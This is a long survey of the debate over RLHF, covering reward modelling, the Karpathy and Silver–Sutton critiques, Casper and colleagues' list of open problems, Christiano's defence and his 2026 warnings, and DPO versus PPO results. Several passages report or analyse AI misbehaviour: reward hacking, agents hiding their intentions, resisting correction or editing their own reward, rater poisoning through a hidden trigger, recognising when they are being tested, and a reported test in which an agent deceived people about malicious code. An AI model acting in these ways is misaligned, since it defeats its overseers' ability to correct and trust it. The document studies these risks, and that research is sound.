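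Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for outcomes too complex for anyone to judge unaided. In this approach, agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. For example, a user training an agent to write a fantasy novel could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. Plain reward modelling resembles finding an x for which φ(x) is true, where the agent proposes x and the user checks it. With an assistant, the problem becomes finding an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y, because the assistant can look for a y that exposes a flaw. It was an open question whether the assistants' errors would accumulate from one round to the next.

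Leike and colleagues present the approach as a research direction that might fail, and they leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow. They say its greatest weakness may be that agents exploit errors in the reward model. In an Atari experiment that they reproduce, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted score rose while its real score collapsed. The main remedy Leike and colleagues propose is to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that people can correct such errors as they appear.

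### AlphaGo trained on human votes

The opposing view's slogan, *RLHF is just barely RL*, comes from a short post that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, published in August 2024 (Karpathy, 2024). AlphaGo learned from the results of the games it played and eventually beat the best human players. Karpathy imagines training it by RLHF instead. Labelers would be shown two board positions at a time and choose the one they preferred. A neural network would learn to predict their choices from perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons, and RL would teach the program to reach positions that the network scored highly.

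He gives two reasons why this would not produce a great player. People's impressions of a position can mislead, since the aim is to win, not to reach positions that look good. The second problem, which he considers much worse, is that the policy would soon find bad positions, unlike any in the training data, that the network happened to score very highly. Developers could add these positions to the training data, but the policy would then find others.

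Karpathy thinks RLHF for language models has two problems. The reward model gives high scores to responses that raters tend to like, which may not solve the user's problem. After too much training, the language model may also answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the" because the reward model rates it as excellent. Developers therefore stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo could train for much longer because the rules of Go determine who has won.

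The structure of the task also supports Karpathy's slogan. RLHF for chatbots is usually a one-step bandit problem with a fixed reward model, and Kaufmann and colleagues also frame it as a bandit problem. Much of RL deals with actions that change what the agent faces next, so it may have to accept a loss now for a gain later, but a chatbot's response to one training prompt doesn't affect the next prompt.

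However, textbooks treat bandit problems as the simplest form of RL, and the restriction to one step comes from how developers train chatbots. The simulated robots of 2017 acted over many steps, and their reward model kept learning from new comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues' description of a human who iteratively refines the objective fits those experiments well, but it hardly fits Amazon's Rufus-Air, whose developers used an existing reward model and collected no new labels.

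The AlphaGo example is also weaker evidence against reward modelling than it first appears, because Karpathy's labelers judge positions in the middle of a game. To judge them well, they would need to know which positions lead to wins, which is the credit assignment that Leike and colleagues want to leave to the agent. If the labelers compared finished games, anyone who knew the rules could pick the one the program had won. The reward model would then learn something close to the true objective, though the policy might still find errors in it.

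Go doesn't need a learned reward, so the example mainly shows that the true reward works better than a learned approximation when both are available. The 2017 results on Enduro are an exception.

Karpathy still considered RLHF a net benefit, mainly because people can choose a good answer more easily than they can write one. This reason is close to the second assumption of Leike and colleagues. He also thought that RL with objective rewards would be far more powerful, but that nobody had yet convincingly shown it on a language model at scale in an open domain, because it was hard to find an objective reward for tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke.

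Developers soon began using RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding puzzles. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes this RL on verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training. Developers added it without dropping RLHF, and Lambert notes that reasoning models trained this way still use large amounts of RLHF. Karpathy also has doubts about RL itself. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, he considers its reward functions unreliable and easy to game, and thinks that people learn by more efficient methods that nobody has properly invented for AI yet. He still expected RL fine-tuning to keep growing.

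### Judging an action before its consequences

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) places its criticism of RLHF within a history of AI. RL agents first mastered simulated problems with precise rewards, such as board games, but could not progress to open-ended tasks. Language models then handled a much wider range of tasks by learning from human text and preferences. Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years instead of single conversations.

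Silver and Sutton credit RLHF with rapid progress but argue that it bypassed core concepts of RL, including the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. In the interview with Patel, Sutton gives the example of capturing a piece in chess, which raises the estimated chance of winning. This rise reinforces the move immediately, before the game ends. In RLHF, they say, human experts take the place of these machine-made estimates. This is not literally true of every system, since PPO trains a value model. But in the usual setup that model predicts only the score an answer will get, not what happens to a person who acts on it.

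Silver and Sutton say that human data also reduced the need for exploration, because pretraining already makes a model much more likely to choose some actions than others. They say that reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a world model, which an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions.

Their central argument is about whether an action is judged before or after its consequences are known. In what they call human prejudgement, an expert evaluates an agent's action, or picks the best of several, without seeing its consequences. A grounded reward measures an action's effect in the world. For a health assistant, it might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and for a language tutor, it might be exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives grounded feedback on the recipe, while an expert who only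 reads the recipe prejudges it.

Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism. People moved past such ideas by doing experiments, and more approval from the same experts would not have helped.

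This criticism applies more to the usual training of chatbots than to the agenda of Leike and colleagues, who also want people to judge outcomes. A rater comparing possible moves would probably have rejected Move 37, but a rater comparing finished games would have favoured the game that contained it. Even with prejudgement, an agent may do considerably better than its raters could, because it is limited by what they can recognise as good, not by what they can do themselves.

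Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof and AlphaZero as evidence for learning from experience. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go. These systems show that agents can go beyond human examples when a program can check success exactly. They provide much weaker support for rewards based on heart rates or exam results, which only partly measure health or knowledge of a language.

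Sutton has since extended the criticism to language models as a whole. He told Patel that they have no goal and no ground truth, so there is no right thing for them to say. Patel objected that models can have the goal of solving mathematical problems. Sutton accepted that finding a proof can be a goal, but said that mathematics is closer to computation and planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He also rejected starting with a language model and adding experience later. He said this was not a mistake in principle, but that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge have always become locked into it.

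Both men have now founded companies to pursue their alternative. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. Investors valued the company at $5 billion by September, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In July, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode about Oak Lab, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

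### Human judgement at a higher level

The world contains many measurable signals but does not determine which of them an agent should pursue. Silver and Sutton recognise that users could not direct an assistant that maximised a single signal. They therefore suggest using a neural network to select and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and adjusting the network over time based on the user's satisfaction.

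They call this a bi-level optimisation and describe it in words. A simple version in symbols uses a list of grounded signals g and a list of weights w:

lower level: π_w is the policy that maximises the average of w · g;

upper level: choose w to maximise the user's satisfaction with π_w.

Suppose a fitness assistant gives too much weight to daily steps, and its user complains of exhaustion. The upper level would reduce the weight on steps and perhaps increase the weight on sleep. The assistant would then learn a new policy from the measurements, without needing the user to judge each recommendation.

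Silver and Sutton's proposal still learns a reward from human feedback. It closely resembles the 2011 method of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, which used an expert's rankings to learn weights on a robot's measured sensor and motor states. Silver and Sutton note that grounded human feedback could serve as the agent's single overall objective. Their proposal differs from ordinary RLHF for chatbots in that people judge results they have experienced, and in how much the agent learns between judgements. It does not remove the problem of where the reward comes from, which supports the view that RLHF addresses a central problem of RL.

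### Byrnes's objection

A grounded reward can still be the wrong one. The points in CoastRunners were grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, because they measured what the boat did in its environment, but the agent drove in circles. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align RL agents, examines this problem in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn mainly by RL, but expects their proposal to produce agents indifferent to human welfare.

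Byrnes begins with their own examples. An agent that gets its reward from a user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. One that gets its reward from Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into expressing satisfaction. For the bi-level scheme, he imagines an upper level that weights 100 signals. If every weighting leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

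Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward as its effects appear, before an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, although they say perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Byrnes agrees that such corrections work today. He argues that they will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee them, because it will treat being corrected or switched off as an obstacle and hide its intentions. A value function can add another problem because the agent uses it to evaluate a plan before any reward arrives. If the agent carries out a plan to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function, a later correction comes too late.

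Byrnes's argument is about agents far more capable than those of 2025, and he supports it with hypothetical cases and analogies to people, not experiments. His claim that every combination of signals is dangerous is a conjecture. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has a convincing plan for one. Still, his point about satisfaction signals applies to the upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme, and they do not explain how to protect that level.

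It also applies to RLHF, and Kaufmann and colleagues list manipulation of the human teacher among the possible pitfalls. But a chatbot trained on single answers has little opportunity to plan how to manipulate its raters. Byrnes acknowledges that shorter goals might reduce the danger, though they would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He also considers present chatbots safer in one respect, because they inherit much of their behaviour from human text. The features that limit RLHF as a form of RL may therefore also make it less dangerous.

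Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within about a day, and Byrnes answered there. Silver had already discussed the problem on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. Silver said that an agent that recognised human distress could change its mix of goals before it did serious harm. He did not claim to have the answers, and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

### The facts in dispute

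Some of this disagreement is about what counts as RL, which no experiment can settle, but the rest depends on questions that researchers can investigate. One is whether the RL step adds anything that a supervised method such as DPO can't provide. If it doesn't, even "barely RL" may overstate the role of RL in RLHF on language models. Another is whether comparisons reflect what people want accurately enough to serve as an objective, as Leike and colleagues assume.

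Karpathy's argument depends on how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before quality falls, and on whether new feedback delays that point or only leads the policy to make different errors. The ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe depends on whether people, alone or with AI assistance, can recognise work that is better than they could produce themselves. Robots and other systems that act over many steps test whether learned rewards also work outside the one-step setting. The number of open-ended tasks with a measurable result that an agent can safely maximise also matters, because someone still has to judge the others.

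## Two views of whether RLHF's faults can be repaired

Neither side considers RLHF reliable as it stands. Raters make mistakes, reward models misjudge unfamiliar outputs, and policies exploit both kinds of error. Some researchers think many of these faults are built into the method and that developers must therefore add other safeguards or replace it. Others see RLHF as a basic version of a sound approach, which better feedback and testing can improve.

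### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the most detailed case for built-in limits. They sort 23 problems by whether they arise in human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is not a form of RLHF. They class 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental. The reward model has the largest share of fundamental problems, with four out of five.

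One tractable problem is that raters may not see everything that matters. In a case the survey cites, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked the same in the images. Developers can address this by showing raters all the information the policy has. A malicious rater could also plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, which calls for better vetting and quality checks. RL also makes a model's outputs less varied, but other forms of RL can aim for a chosen spread of answers.

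One of the fundamental problems is a trade-off between how informative feedback is and how much effort it takes to give. Suppose a rater always values action A at 1, but values action B at 10 in 40 percent of cases and at 0 in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, yet the rater prefers A in 60 percent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Numerical ratings would record how much better B sometimes is, but they take more thought. Casper and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable in practice.

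Other fundamental problems remain even if every label is correct. Many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons but score new outputs differently. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards if that goal coincided with the right one throughout training. The survey also counts overoptimisation, misled raters and people's inability to judge very difficult work as fundamental problems.

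The most speculative problem the survey lists is that optimal RL agents tend to seek power, because power helps achieve most goals. For example, a question-answering model might steer users away from hard topics. This incentive arises only if training rewards whole conversations rather than single answers.

Casper and colleagues say that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is soft, and some of their labels are hard to defend. They class careless mistakes as tractable, although nobody can eliminate them. They also class vulnerability to hostile users as tractable, although they say that nobody has yet achieved guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks. Yet they class a reward model's errors on new outputs as fundamental while saying that better sampling can and should reduce them. Their reason, that no finite sample fully represents an unlimited range of cases, applies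 to all machine learning. They also say that the difficulty of serving people with conflicting preferences is a general problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A "fundamental" problem is therefore one that RLHF alone cannot eliminate, but other methods may not eliminate it either, and it may still be possible to reduce it to a tolerable level.

### Layers of safeguards and disclosure

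Casper and colleagues expect some faults to remain, so they recommend combining safety measures that fail in different ways. If two checks each miss 10 percent of harmful outputs and their misses are independent, only 1 percent get past both, but if they miss the same outputs, the second check adds nothing. They warn that independent checks may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

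Some of the proposed measures improve RLHF itself, including AI assistance for raters, feedback on particular parts of an answer, and reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. Others supplement RLHF, such as training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, flagging unusual inputs, having outsiders test the model, and studying its internal workings.

The survey also asks companies that use RLHF for high-stakes applications to disclose how they do it, to the public or to auditors. They would report how they chose and trained raters, what type of feedback they collected, which loss function the reward model used, and how it handled disagreement among raters. They would also report how they evaluated the reward model and the policy, and how they plan to catch failures after release. Companies could disclose privately any details that would help others copy dangerous capabilities.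 Disclosure wouldn't repair faults, but it would make them easier to find. For instance, if a company had treated disagreement as noise, an auditor would know that majority views had probably prevailed.

### Preferences as the wrong target

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a system that predicted people's preferences perfectly would have the wrong target.

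Some critics of RLHF argue that preferences are not basic, because people form them from values such as honesty or health. A preference records only that a person ranks one option above another. A system that learns the ranking without the reasons may extend it to new situations in ways the person would reject.

Sometimes a person's values don't rank their options. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A reward function assigns each option a number, so it must either score one higher or score them equally. But if the options were equally good, a slightly higher income abroad would be enough to make moving the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't be.

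Preferences also change as people learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances. An assistant that maximises a person's current preferences may change those preferences in undesirable ways. Combining past, present and future preferences requires deciding how much each should count, which can't be determined from the preferences themselves.

Tan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be an ideal of good assistance. An assistant that met this standard would admit that some choices are hard, leave those choices to the user, avoid manipulation, and refuse to harm others.

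They also observe that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Labelers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it, so their choices are evidence about a standard. They also accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Their objection is therefore strongest against using one learned reward for an assistant that someone uses for years, and much weaker against training on comparisons in general. Adopting their target would also leave the technical faults in place, because a reward model can be wrong about good assistance as easily as about preferences.

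### RLHF as a first step

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robot and Atari experiments, defends this line of research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Since 2015 he has believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate a model's actions by their expected consequences, and to train the model to take highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and perhaps to fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it made a harmful move too quickly for anyone to correct, which he calls a treacherous turn.

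Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to dismissed RLHF because they thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. Christiano worked on RLHF partly to remove this obstacle. He argues that researchers can learn more from a working system's failures than from predictions about them, and that it is hard to persuade people to fix a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built.

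More ambitious methods need the same components. Recursive reward modelling and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, both involve learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. Christiano thinks they could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than people.

Casper and colleagues cite this argument without rejecting it. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as RLHF. Christiano treats AI assistance for raters as an improvement to RLHF. Casper and colleagues also list it among the possible remedies, but say that solving the problem of judging superhuman work would mean no longer using human feedback the way RLHF does. The two sides could therefore accept the same future method and still disagree about whether it repairs or replaces RLHF. Whether people with AI assistance can judge such work well enough is an empirical question.

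Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with weak overseers whose judgements stronger overseers then check. He also thinks that without RLHF, developers would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. This answers the objection better for research than for products, since a company may stop looking for problems once the visible ones disappear. Casper and colleagues warn that many of RLHF's failures will tend to be hard for people to notice.

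### Whether RLHF mainly speeds up commercial AI

Some safety researchers think RLHF has done more harm than good because it makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied in January 2023 that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more important. He also argued that holding it back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he saw limited value in delaying progress before then. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

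In the comments, Oliver Habryka objected that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had affected AI progress as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that comparisons of OpenAI's supervised and RLHF-trained models showed only modest differences. He attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to its conversational design, easy access, and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

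Habryka's attribution is too strong, because ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in its supervised training. But Christiano's reply depends on a guess about a product that nobody released. The InstructGPT comparisons can't settle this, because they don't show how much investment would have followed without RL.

### A repair with a statistical guarantee

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, offer a repair for one specific fault. Ordinary RLHF can produce a model that is too harmful on average without giving the developer any warning. Their method limits the probability of this. (The Reinforcement Learning Journal's *RLJ 2025* (2025) lists the paper with "Guarantees" in place of "Constraints".)

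The method learns two scores from separate sets of comparisons, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. It splits the available prompts in two. On one part, it trains a policy to maximise the reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit. The policy then answers the other prompts, and the method calculates an upper bound on its true average cost:

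U = average cost + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The developer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of error. With the limit set at zero, the method returns the policy if U is zero or less, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

Suppose the average cost is −0.5, s is 4 and δ is 10 percent. With 400 test answers, U is about −0.24, so the policy passes. With 100 answers, U is about 0.02, and the same policy fails because there is too little evidence.

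The method can return an unsafe policy only if the true average cost is above zero while its upper bound, U, is not. The true average exceeds U with probability at most δ. Reporting "No Solution Found" counts as safe. The theorem assumes that the test samples are independent and that their average cost follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance when people rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

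The safety guarantee also covers only the average cost that a model predicts, not the harm that people suffer. One answer with a cost of 50 could be offset by 99 with a cost of −1, giving an average of −0.49. The limit itself is partly arbitrary because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every cost would change which policies pass. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, had extra training terms that raised the costs of harmful answers and lowered those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out.

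In 30 trials with a small language model and δ at 10 percent, every policy passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials without a failure would happen only about 4 percent of the time. These trials measured safety with the learned cost, so they don't test whether the learned cost matches real harm. A separate comparison on 100 new prompts provides some evidence that it does. GPT-4 judged the new method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties.

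*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents a related method that gives guarantees about how well a policy performs. Such methods can bound the error from limited test data, but they don't remove the problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental, because the score being estimated can itself be wrong.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the risk for the next year at about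 10 percent. Both estimates are his personal judgement.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton and Christiano described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Training rewards a model for a high score, which is different from wanting to help, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site. When people obstructed the agent, it used a false identity to persuade them that the code was acceptable. It deceived people to complete a task, but RLHF may not have been the cause, because such agents also go through other kinds of training.

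*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said models can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. This threatens the repairs as well as RLHF. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass both its training and an outside evaluation, so both safeguards would fail at once. It could also pass a statistical test like that of Chittepu and colleagues if it could tell the test prompts from real ones.

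The warning is consistent with much of what Christiano wrote in 2023, when he already called RLHF a basic solution and expected its simple versions to fail. But he has become much more pessimistic about the timing. In 2023 he thought it very unclear whether the failures would become fatal before AI had transformed society, and he expected that solving tractable problems would give a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman systems. He also thought it unwise to slow AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. By 2026, Constantin reports, he wanted AI laboratories to stop their work on algorithms "right now". He may still have been right to develop RLHF, but it is useful as a first step only if there is time to take the next steps.

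## Whether the reinforcement learning step is needed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on people's comparisons with a supervised loss, without a reward model, a value model or the sampling of new answers. If it works as well as RLHF, RL is only one of several ways to fit a model to comparisons. In theory, the two methods have the same optimum. In most controlled comparisons, however, training on new answers sampled from the policy works better, and much of the theoretical work since 2024 is about why.

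### From the optimal policy to a supervised loss

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues use this formula in reverse. If every reward has an optimal policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it is optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

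Nobody can compute Z(x), but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers' scores. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, that difference is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · log(π\*(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − β · log(π\*(B | x)/π₀(B | x)),

and Z(x) has cancelled. The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*. For one comparison the DPO loss is

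loss = −log σ(β · log(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − β · log(π(B | x)/π₀(B | x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It requires only the probabilities that two networks assign to two existing texts, so a developer can differentiate it and train by gradient descent.

β · log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward. Suppose again that the reference model gives answers A and B 50 percent each, that their rewards are 1 and 0, and that β is 0.5. People then choose A 73 percent of the time. With enough comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1, so 0.5 · log(π(A)/π(B)) = 1. The odds of A over B are then e² to 1, or 7.39 to 1, which gives A a probability of about 88 percent. RL with the true reward has the same optimum.

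Each training step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and the change is larger when the implicit reward ranks them wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be put in the DPO form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. This changes neither people's predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so the DPO form loses no generality. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

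### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation assumes that the policy network can express the optimal policy and that the comparisons determine the score of every answer that matters. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong with too few comparisons. The reference model writes answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never writes answer 3. In the only comparison, answer 1 beats answer 2. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for these two answers, and it is at its minimum whenever answer 2 has probability zero. A policy that gives answer 1 in 10 percent of cases and answer 3 in the other 90 percent therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged answer 3. RL with a KL penalty cannot produce this policy, because an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays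 at zero.

This example depends on perfectly consistent choices, which under the Bradley–Terry model would require an infinite difference in reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can also fail when rewards are bounded. Their analysis depends on coverage, which is how well the answers in the data represent the answers a policy might give. Global coverage requires a constant C such that no possible policy makes any answer more than C times as probable as the reference model does. One possible policy always gives the answer that the reference model makes least probable, so C must be at least as large as the number of possible answers, which is enormous.

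Song and colleagues show that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only with global coverage. RL only needs the ratio to stay moderate for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. This is because RL samples answers from the policy itself, so it can measure the divergence and penalise it. DPO computes its ratios only on answers in the data set, so on other answers the policy may move away from the reference model without affecting the loss.

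These are worst-case results. A real network generalises from the answers it has seen to similar ones, and Song and colleagues argue that DPO's success depends on this generalisation. It may also explain why DPO often makes the preferred answers less probable along with the rejected ones. If both answers in a pair are mediocre, a developer would want probability to move to a better, unseen answer. As a partial remedy, Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty, estimated from fresh unlabelled samples, to the DPO loss. HyPO beat DPO on summarisation and stayed closer to the reference model, so some of RL's advantage probably comes from this tighter constraint.

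### PPO against DPO

In early 2024, models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks. In general dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, and judged the rest to be ties.

The difference was far larger on a safety data set, where PPO produced safe answers 99.5 percent of the time and DPO 55.4 percent. Much of this gap came from a mismatch between the model's own answers and those in the data. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the data set, DPO's rate rose to 71.8 percent. They then repeated DPO in rounds, with the model writing new answers each time and a learned reward model labelling them. After four rounds the rate was 99.9 percent, although an automatic evaluator still rated the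 answers much less helpful than PPO's.

DPO did worst at competitive programming. On one set of problems, a 34-billion-parameter model with only supervised training solved 15.2 percent. PPO raised this to 22.4 percent, while DPO lowered it to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Repeated DPO reached 3.2 percent. The feedback came from running test cases, so these results are evidence about verifiable rewards and only indirectly about human preferences.

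PPO also needed a lot of tuning to get good results. On another set of programming problems, a basic version cut the success rate on introductory problems from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4 percent. A team that tested only the basic version would have concluded that RL made the model worse.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. For each of five preference data sets, they trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, with PPO. PPO had the higher average score over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories, on all five data sets, but its average lead was only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Nearly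 all of the safety difference came from one data set of public chatbot votes, on which DPO had made the model much less safe.

The choice of data mattered more. Across 14 data sets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's accuracy on school mathematics from 53 to 58 percent, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably have used DPO and spent the savings on better comparisons.

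### Fresh answers against a fixed data set

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, in whether they use a reward model, and in where the training answers come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of where the answers come from by training policies offline and online with the same loss, a close relative of DPO's. Offline training used a fixed set of labelled answer pairs, while online training used pairs newly generated by the current policy and labelled by a preference model fitted to that fixed set. A larger model, with 11 billion parameters, replaced human raters, both labelling the original pairs and evaluating the trained policies.

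Online training generally did better than offline training for the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four data sets. The researchers had tuned the offline runs more heavily, which makes online training's advantage more convincing. Quality eventually fell under both kinds of training, so using a supervised loss does not prevent overoptimisation.

More varied answers don't seem to explain why the online policy did better. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline, but this barely helped on most of the data sets. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that a comparison is useful when the policy might have written those answers at about that point in training. The finished online policy was much better than the starting model, but training offline on pairs it had written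 produced a poor policy. The pairs that worked best included at least one answer from the starting model.

Tang and colleagues also used each policy's own probabilities to guess which of two answers was preferred. The offline policies were right 60 to 70 percent of the time and the online ones about half the time or less, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Increasing the policy to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap in answer quality but did not close it.

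The models were small by today's standards and the judge was artificial, but the design leaves few other explanations. PPO itself may be unnecessary, since a DPO-style loss on fresh pairs keeps much of the benefit. But the cycle in which a policy acts, receives a score and adjusts seems hard to replace, and that cycle is the core of RL whichever loss a developer uses. Tang and colleagues do not think offline methods are bound to fail, because a developer who keeps refreshing the data is in effect training online.

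### Why RL helps when it adds no information

The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and sampling from the policy yields no new human judgements. The data-processing inequality from information theory implies that passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine where the benefit of the reinforcement learning step comes from. They first prove that DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

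Their experiment came close to meeting these conditions, and a gap still appeared. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO in both arms. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new training pair. Both arms used the same starting model, human data and number of training steps. Online DPO won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the margin was similar when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on those comparisons.

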